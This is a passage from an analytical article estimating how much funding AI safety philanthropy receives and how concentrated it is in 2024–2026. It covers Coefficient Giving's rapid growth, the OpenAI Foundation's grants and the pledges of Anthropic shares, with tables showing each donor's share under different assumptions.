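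Much of that apparent growth comes from differences in counting. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* put its giving to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025, which is roughly double. These figures also mean that McAleese's total for 2024 was far too low. Doubling his total to allow for unpublished grants, which seemed pessimistic, still leaves it $41m short. Part of the gap may be training and community work that isn't labelled as AI. The post doesn't mention policy grants, so the full amount for 2024 could be higher.

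Coefficient said in the same post that it was on track to commit over $1bn to this work in 2026. It had committed $352m in August, about as much as in all of 2025.

This was a sudden change of plan. In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could absorb more money later. By May, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of its AI teams, expected to move about $1bn of Good Ventures' money, according to his hiring appeal (Muehlhauser, 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*).

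Coefficient's total for all causes is about twice its $1bn for AI, and the two are easy to confuse. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Coefficient was on track to give away $2bn in 2026. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reported that it announced a $1bn gift to GiveWell, its former parent, in July. That gift, the $1bn for AI and more than $150m for biosecurity together exceed $2bn, so Smith's figure is probably a little low.

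### The largest awards

Coefficient's biggest AI safety grant so far is $160m for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that wants to use AI systems to speed up theoretical alignment research. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108m is the base amount and the other $52m depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other researchers, so anyone adding up AI safety grants could count that money twice.

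Coefficient will give Redwood Research more than $70m over two years. It had already given Redwood $36m in November 2025, according to Smith. Epoch AI's renewed grant is worth $68m over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it in the previous four. Another $10m will help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

Manifund points out that the public database lacks the grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman. These grants total at least $240m. The two public lists showed only $286.9m for 2026 by mid-October, less than Coefficient says it committed in August. Adding the three missing grants brings the total to about $527m, roughly half of the $1bn. The rest must be grants that Coefficient had either not yet made or not yet published.

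The 2025 lists are more settled. The AI fund had 184 grants for that year when Manifund first published its bulletin in July 2026, and only five more by the autumn. The $351m exceeds the AI fund's $324.3m, which Manifund takes as a sign that the database is incomplete. But some of the field-building grants could be in the second fund's list instead.

The 2026 total also overstates annual funding because it counts large multi-year grants in full. The grants to Redwood and Epoch add $138m to the year's commitments but provide about $58m a year over their terms.

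### Why it grew so fast

Coefficient's leaders now think transformative AI may arrive within a few years. The September post cites rapid progress in AI capabilities, AI systems that write software on their own, and revenue growth at the leading AI companies. It also predicts a wave of new philanthropy. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving argues that money they receive now is worth more than money they receive in two years.

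According to the March letter, another reason for the expansion was that better AI models had made it easier to test safety ideas by experiment, so technical research was now short of money and people rather than promising approaches. In early 2025, the organisation asked for technical proposals and planned to award at least $40m. Its technical giving rose from $46m in 2024 to $157m in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Coefficient Giving said Good Ventures was also eager to give faster.

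Changes in procedure made this pace possible. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient approved the Tsimerman grant 12 days after the first conversation, and Resolution's took six weeks. Most of the grants over $20m that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. It has also started looking for people to found new organisations through Project Tailwind, which opened in September 2026 and offers them from $200,000 to more than $200m.

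Staff time is now the main limit on Coefficient's AI grantmaking. Manifund counts 43 people who work on grants in Coefficient's AI teams, so $1bn a year is about $23m per person. Muehlhauser wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct over $30m in their first year, and that without new hires the money would usually go unspent for another year.

One commenter, who had sometimes evaluated grants for SFF, found this hard to believe. He named five groups, including METR and Apollo Research, that he thought could each use another $10m. He asked why Coefficient couldn't distribute millions after a month or two of work if SFF's temporary evaluators could. Muehlhauser replied that some groups' extra plans fell below Coefficient's bar and others were awaiting staff review. He added that some groups were trying to diversify their funding, and that "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money". A group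 that limits how much it takes from Coefficient can therefore stay short of money even when Coefficient wants to give more.

### The field-wide shares

Manifund's table of November 1, 2026 is the most complete list of funders' yearly totals. Its figures for 2025 add up to $566m, of which two Coefficient Giving funds gave 72% ($409m). Counting only Coefficient's AI fund gives 67% ($324m of $481m), and using Coefficient's own total gives 69% ($351m of $508m). The true share is probably between 67% and 72%, because the second fund pays for some AI training and careers work but also for effective altruism projects and work that isn't specific to AI, as Coefficient explained when it set up the funds.

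Coefficient's expected $1bn for 2026 is 54% of the total of about $1.85bn. Nearly all of the $1bn should be for AI, apart from any field-building that covers several risks, because the September post counts biosecurity separately. However, Manifund describes the $1bn as money for catastrophic risks in general, which would include pandemics. If $150m of it were for biosecurity, Coefficient's share would be 50% ($850m of $1.70bn).

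Some money appears in more than one row, because Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2m into Lightcone Commons. Removing BlueDot's whole row, about $3m of AISTOF's money and the Long-Term Future Fund's $2m raises Coefficient's 2026 share by only half a percentage point.

Coefficient's investments could cause a bigger overlap in future. It invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and said in October 2026 that by default it would donate its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, because it wants its AI policy grants to be free of any financial interest in those companies. According to the charity, Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. A compiler could count the same money as AI safety when Coefficient invests it and as global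 health when the charity receives the shares.

The 2026 figures are mostly plans and guesses, and changing them has a much larger effect than removing the overlaps.

| Assumption for 2026 | All funders ($m) | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's table as it stands | 1,852 | 54% |
| Longview gives $350m, Manifund's earlier estimate | 2,002 | 50% |
| OpenAI Foundation left out | 1,602 | 62% |
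| Every other funder gives half of what Manifund expects | 1,426 | 70% |

### Whether other funders kept up

Coefficient's 72% share for 2025 matches the 72% in McAleese's table for 2024 only by coincidence. The older table left out more than $100m of Open Philanthropy's giving and about $68m from SFF, Longview and AISTOF, and the two gaps partly cancelled out.

The next table uses Coefficient's own totals for all three years. The 2024 figures for Longview and AISTOF are the rough estimates given earlier, and SFF's totals cover all its causes.

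| | 2024 ($m) | 2025 ($m) | Expected in 2026 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 168 | 351 | 1,000 |
| SFF, Longview, AISTOF, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund or its successor | 87 | 117 | 316 |
| Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences | – | 40 | 120 |
| Funders with nothing recorded for 2025 | – | – | 416 |
| Coefficient's share of the first two rows | 66% | 75% | 76% |
| Coefficient's share of all rows | 66% | 69% | 54% |

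Giving by the five funders in the second row rose by about a third in 2025, while Coefficient's doubled. In 2026, their giving is expected to grow about as fast as Coefficient's, which would leave Coefficient's share of the first two rows almost unchanged. With Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences included, Coefficient's share also barely changes, from 69% in 2025 to an expected 70% in 2026.

The whole fall to 54% therefore depends on the $416m from funders with nothing recorded for 2025. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250m of that, and it had not published a list of its AI grants by November 1. Some of the rest isn't new money, since Astralis was already making grants in 2025, Tallinn and Moskovitz pay for part of Lightcone Commons, and BlueDot's grants depend partly on Coefficient. Newcomers did not offset Coefficient's growth in 2025, and they will do so in 2026 only if several of them,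 above all the OpenAI Foundation, carry out their plans.

### Good Ventures' own share

Coefficient no longer directs only Good Ventures' money. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed more than $100m from other donors in 2024, across all causes, and more than twice that by November 2025. The March letter put the 2025 figure at over $200m, out of more than $1bn in total.

Good Ventures still accounted for most of the growth, though its share of the money Coefficient directed fell from about 85% to 80%. Coefficient's total rose by more than 50% in 2025, so it was at most about $670m in 2024. Good Ventures' contribution therefore grew from roughly $570m to $800m, while other donors' contributions grew by about $100m.

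Coefficient hasn't said how much of the other donors' money went to AI safety. Its two large pooled funds are for reducing lead poisoning and for economic growth and abundance, so much of that money probably went to other causes. The next table shows how much the 2025 figures depend on the amount that went to AI safety.

| Other donors' $200m | Good Ventures ($m) | All donors ($m) | Good Ventures' share |
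|---|---|---|---|
| All for other causes | 409 | 566 | 72% |
| 35% for AI, the same proportion as Coefficient's total giving | 409 | 636 | 64% |
| All for AI, and missing from the public lists | 409 | 766 | 53% |
| All for AI, and included in the public lists | 209 | 566 | 37% |

The last row is arithmetically possible but very unlikely, because Coefficient generally keeps other donors' grants out of its lists. A more realistic lower bound is 53%, or 48% if only the AI fund is counted. The upper bound is 72%. Adding FLI's spending would lower all these shares by a few percentage points. The top two donors gave 74% of the total if FLI's spending is included as Buterin's money and the $200m is left out.

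In 2026, Moskovitz is also paying $29m of SFF's round and has offered about $5m for the first round of Lightcone Commons. If Good Ventures supplies all of Coefficient's $1bn, as Muehlhauser's figure suggests, the household's total including these sums is $1,034m, or 56% of the $1.85bn. That is about two percentage points more than Coefficient's share alone.

The lower bound for 2026 depends on how much other donors give on Coefficient's advice. If that money doubles again to $400m, all of it goes to AI safety and none is in Manifund's table, the household's share would be 46% ($1,034m of $2,252m). Muehlhauser expected other donors' money to come on top of Good Ventures' $1bn. If the $400m were instead part of Coefficient's $1bn, the share would be 34%.

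### Attempts to reduce the dependence

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025, and turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join. The main purpose of the change was to attract more donors, and the team that works with them grew from two people to ten in 2025. The old name had also led journalists to think the organisation was part of OpenAI, and some applicants to mistake it for George Soros's Open Society Foundations.

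Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient could serve more donors because she and Moskovitz were approaching a "spend-down rate", the pace at which they would give away their fortune in their lifetimes. Good Ventures still planned to increase its giving, and its AI grants are now set to grow faster than they did in 2025.

The new funds may also do less for AI safety than for other causes. Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that it typically advises AI donors on their own gifts instead of pooling the money. By May 2026 it was advising dozens of them, some with billions of dollars to give, according to Muehlhauser. He didn't say how much they were giving, so it is impossible to tell whether the advice has noticeably lowered Good Ventures' share.

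Coefficient also sometimes matches other donors' gifts dollar for dollar, but it hasn't published how much money this has raised. Its largest AI grant, however, went to Resolution, which is starting with Coefficient as its only funder and plans to look for others once its research has shown some success.

Grantees' own limits are easier to test. If a group takes no more than half of its money from Coefficient, it must get at least as much from other sources. The other funders in Manifund's table gave $157m in 2025. If they were the only other source of money, groups with such a limit could have received at most $157m of Coefficient's $409m. At least $252m, or about 62%, would then have gone to groups that got more than half of their funding from Coefficient.

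That 62% is only a rough guide. Adding FLI's spending lowers it to 50%, and some groups also had small donors, government grants or their own income. Coefficient's multi-year awards raise the figure because they count in full in 2025. It still seems unlikely that most of Coefficient's money went to groups that got less than half of their funding from it.

The research nonprofit FAR AI shows how a long list of supporters can hide dependence on Coefficient. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announced commitments made during 2025 by "a diverse group of leading organizations", including Schmidt Sciences, SFF and CSET. But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* lists a single Coefficient grant of $28.7m over three years, made in September 2025. If the total was slightly over $30m, that grant was about 95% of it. Open Philanthropy was also the main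 funder of CSET, one of the other supporters.

Bringing more donors to Coefficient can also increase the share of grants that Coefficient chooses, even though the money comes from more sources. If the other donors' $200m in 2025 all went to AI safety, Good Ventures' share of the field's funding was 53% instead of 72%, but Coefficient chose or recommended 80% of the field's grants by value ($609m of $766m). A donor who goes to an independent adviser such as Longview lowers both percentages.

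## Money from OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 and 2026

The forecast that Coefficient Giving's share will fall to 54% in 2026 depends heavily on the $250m that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation. Manifund's table has no row for Anthropic's founders and employees, although they have pledged far more than the whole field has ever spent.

### The OpenAI Foundation

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised as a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation holds 26% of the company and can appoint its board, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) values the holding at $140.2bn in shares and $26.8bn in rights to more shares as of the end of 2025. That makes the foundation the richest charity in the United States.

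The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41m to more than 200 groups in 2025, roughly 0.025% of its assets. Its giving has since sped up, with $1bn in grant commitments approved and hundreds of millions paid out over about eight months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times report. As of late September, the foundation had approved over $750m but had paid out nearly $200m, according to Inside Philanthropy figures quoted by Manifund.

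The foundation's AI safety work is part of its AI resilience programme, run by Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. The programme covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130m in AI resilience grants and would share them soon, but by November 1 it had not published a list. The tax filing behind the December news reports covers 2025, so it doesn't include these grants.

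The foundation has been more open about its other programmes. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) names all 163 nonprofits that will share $50m for community services, the arts and local journalism. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125m for scientific datasets and names some of the projects. None of this money is for AI safety.

Manifund's $250m is therefore a guess that the foundation will nearly double the $130m by the end of the year. Counting only the $130m raises Coefficient's expected share from 54% to 58%. Even the $130m may be too high, because McAleese's definition of AI safety would exclude much of the programme. If the programme's four areas get equal amounts and only model safety counts, the foundation's figure drops to about $33m and Coefficient's share rises to 61%.

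It is also debatable whether this is philanthropy from outside the companies. The 2024 calculation excluded OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants because they were company money. The foundation is a charity, so its grants belong in the total, but a grantee that wants to be independent of OpenAI has good reason to treat them as company money too.

### Three promises of Anthropic shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The offering raised a record $81.3bn at $83 a share and valued the company at about $1.5tn (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). Three promises depend on those shares.

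The largest pledge comes from Anthropic's seven founders, who have each promised 80% of their equity to philanthropy. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledge was worth $112bn at the offering price. A month earlier, Sataua (2026) had valued it at $79.4bn in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, using the price in the last private funding round. In its securities filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. They could use private foundations, donor-advised funds or direct gifts to charities.

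Employees can also pledge shares to charity, which Anthropic matches three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff. A longer-serving employee who gives shares worth $1m therefore directs $4m to charity. The matching shares are Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as ordinary shares but almost no voting rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). About half of the staff take part.

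TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23bn of stock, which the company would match with another $53bn at $95 a share, an average rate of 2.3 to 1. If the estimates are right, about 65% of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher rate.

The third promise comes from Anthropic itself. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a Public Benefit Fund with 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company's total. The board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offering price, which would put the first increase at about $124.50 a share. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it can pay individuals as well as make grants to charities. Anthropic named helping workers who lose out to AI as a possible use. It said its AI safety research would mostly stay inside the company. It has not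 said when the fund will start giving.

The Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the three promises cover roughly 20% of its shares. The figures above add up to about 18%: 8% from the founders, 5% for the fund and just under 5% from employees and the match. Rounding could explain the gap, or employees may have pledged more than TechCrunch thought.

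### How little of it is AI safety funding so far

A pledge has to pass through several stages before it becomes an AI safety grant. The next table shows the value of all three pledges at $83 a share.

| | Promised | In donor-advised funds | Grants made | Grants to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | $112bn | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Employees, including the match | $66bn | Perhaps $0.9–1.3bn by March 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
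| Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | – | None announced | None announced |

A donor-advised fund is a charitable account. Donors give up the money or shares when they contribute them, but can wait years before recommending grants because the law sets no minimum annual payout. Nobody has published how much Anthropic stock is in these accounts. The best clue is a non-cash expense of more than $660m that Anthropic recorded between October 2025 and March 2026 for matching employees' gifts, reported in Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. If Anthropic matched every gift three for one, employees gave $220m and the total was $880m. If it matched every gift one for one, the total was $1.32bn. These estimates assume that the expense was for shares Anthropic had already handed over, and that they all went into donor-advised funds.

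The $660m is also only about 1% of the $53bn in matches that TechCrunch expects. The share price has risen since those matches were made, but even a tenfold rise would bring them to only 12% of the expected amount, so most of the employees' promised giving is still to come.

This money can't come quickly, because most shareholders have to wait up to 180 days from November 18 before selling. That restriction lasts until mid-May 2027, but could end earlier once Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. Many employees can't give away most of their shares before then either. The founders have to wait up to 365 days, though some of their shares could be released after around 180. They may have other money to give sooner. The US Treasury secretary said that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO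 raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

Anthropic has made some gifts that don't depend on these promises, though the money can be slow to reach charities. It pledged $50m to a donor-advised fund for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, and the first grants totaled $500,000. It has also committed $200m for work on AI's effects on jobs and $150m for a fellowship that places people in nonprofits.

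Of Anthropic's gifts, the closest to AI safety philanthropy is $40m to Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards on AI. This is more than Tallinn is paying for SFF's 2026 round, but the totals used here exclude it because it is a company's political spending. Anthropic and OpenAI are also among the backers of the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27m run by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute has not published how much each backer contributed.

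The field's totals may already include unidentified gifts from some employees. Longview and AISTOF don't name their donors, and either could have clients who work at Anthropic.

### If 1% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety

One per cent of the $112bn pledge is $1.12bn, slightly more than the $1bn that Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. The founders could reach that sum by giving away 5% of their pledge in a year, with a fifth of that money going to AI safety. They have not publicly committed to either figure. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, presented the pledge as a response to extreme concentration of wealth, which suggests giving to other causes. But Olson notes that the founders and some employees have close ties to effective altruism, the movement behind much of the field's existing funding.

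The table below adds $1.12bn to Manifund's $1.85bn for 2026 and changes only who gives that added money. In the last row, the hypothetical donors are 500 employees giving $2.24m each. Each row of Manifund's table counts as one donor.

| Source of the extra $1.12bn | Largest donor | Largest-donor share | Top-two share | Equivalent number of equal donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra money | Coefficient | 54% | 67% | 3.0 |
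| One fund | The new fund | 38% | 71% | 3.7 |
| Seven founders, $160m each | Coefficient | 34% | 42% | 6.7 |
| 500 employees | Coefficient | 34% | 42% | 7.8 |

A single new fund would lower the largest donor's share but raise the top two donors' combined share, much as SFF's growth did in 2023. A group that both Coefficient and the new fund turned down would have access to a smaller share of the field's money than it does now. If seven founders gave separately instead, concentration would fall much more. Replacing the seven with 500 employees would lower it only slightly further, because most of the remaining concentration comes from Coefficient's $1bn.

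The result depends heavily on the 1% figure. At 0.1%, the extra money is $112m and Coefficient still gives 51% of the total, whoever the new donors are. At 5%, the extra money is $5.6bn. If it all came from a single fund, that fund would provide 75% of the field's money, close to Musk's share of gifts in 2015. If seven founders gave it separately, Coefficient would provide only 13% of the total.

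The 2026 total in these figures also includes money that mostly could not arrive before 2027. If every existing funder doubled its giving by 2027, one fund with $1.12bn would provide 23% of the total and Coefficient 41%.

At Coefficient's rate of about $23m per grantmaker, choosing grants for the $1.12bn would take 48 more grantmakers. Many employees will probably want advice on where to give. If half of the $1.12bn followed Coefficient's recommendations, Coefficient would choose 52% of the field's grants by value, though its own donors supplied only 34% of the money.

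### Many donors, one share price

Founders and employees are listed as separate donors in the last two rows of the table, but their fortunes all depend on Anthropic, as the FTX Foundation's depended on FTX. If Anthropic's shares collapse, they will all become poorer at once, although they still decide separately what to give. The next table compares the risk of a company collapsing with the risk of a single donor deciding to stop giving, by showing how much of the field's $2.97bn would disappear in each case.

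| | One fund | Seven founders | 500 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the new donors stops giving | 38% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| The share price halves, and gifts with it | 19% | 19% | 19% |

Having many donors protects grantees well if one donor changes its mind, as Good Ventures did in 2024, but it doesn't protect them at all if the share price falls.

The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, cutting the value of the founders' pledge by about $32bn. But giving need not fall as much as wealth when donors give such a small part of what they have. If the shares lost half their value, the founders could still give $1.12bn by giving 2% of the pledge instead of 1%. After a 90% fall, they would have to give 10% to reach the same amount.

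FTX's grantees had a worse problem than a fall in share price, because the donor's wealth vanished and its creditors could demand past grants back. A lower share price alone gives nobody a claim on completed gifts, and donor-advised funds can sell the shares once the restrictions end and hold something safer. Nearly all of the money has been promised but not yet given, and that money is most at risk.

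Anthropic employees' common interests may matter more than the share price. A policy group that wants strict limits on AI companies would be asking them to fund work that could reduce the value of the shares they keep. The employees also have many of the same colleagues and probably similar views about which risks are serious. Political pressure could affect them all at once, since the Trump White House has attacked the company's links to effective altruism.

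Giving away shares wouldn't fully remove the founders' conflict of interest. They will vote together through a company that controls 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. According to Sataua, a founder can give away 98% of their stake and still have a say in how that company votes. The company doesn't control their donations, so the seven founders could still fund quite different causes from one another.

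Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's people make different choices about giving. Half of the staff don't use the match, and the first announced gift from a founder is for children's savings accounts. This is little evidence of how they give to AI safety, where none of their grants are public. For a technical research team, 500 employees would probably be close to 500 chances of funding, but for a group that campaigns against Anthropic, they would probably be equivalent to one donor.

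### Donors who keep their distance

Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson told the New York Times that in 2025 they moved their stake to a nonprofit so they would not profit from it personally. They have not named the nonprofit, and the value of the stake isn't public.

Any AI safety grants from that nonprofit belong with the couple's other giving. If it gave $100m in 2026 that is not in Manifund's table, the household's share would be 58%, including the $1,034m it is already expected to give through Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons. Counting the nonprofit as a new donor would put the household's share at 53%. The transfer also leaves the nonprofit's assets tied to Anthropic's share price, unless it has sold the shares. Macroscopic, another early investor, may have the same exposure.

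Astralis and FLI refuse money from AI companies, but they are too small to replace what their grantees might lose by doing the same. Astralis expects to provide $100m in 2026, and FLI spent $46m in 2025. Together that is about 8% of the field's expected funding, or 5% if Anthropic's founders or employees added $1.12bn. Coefficient would still provide about 62% of the money available to a group that turned down the OpenAI Foundation and everyone at Anthropic, however much Anthropic's employees gave.
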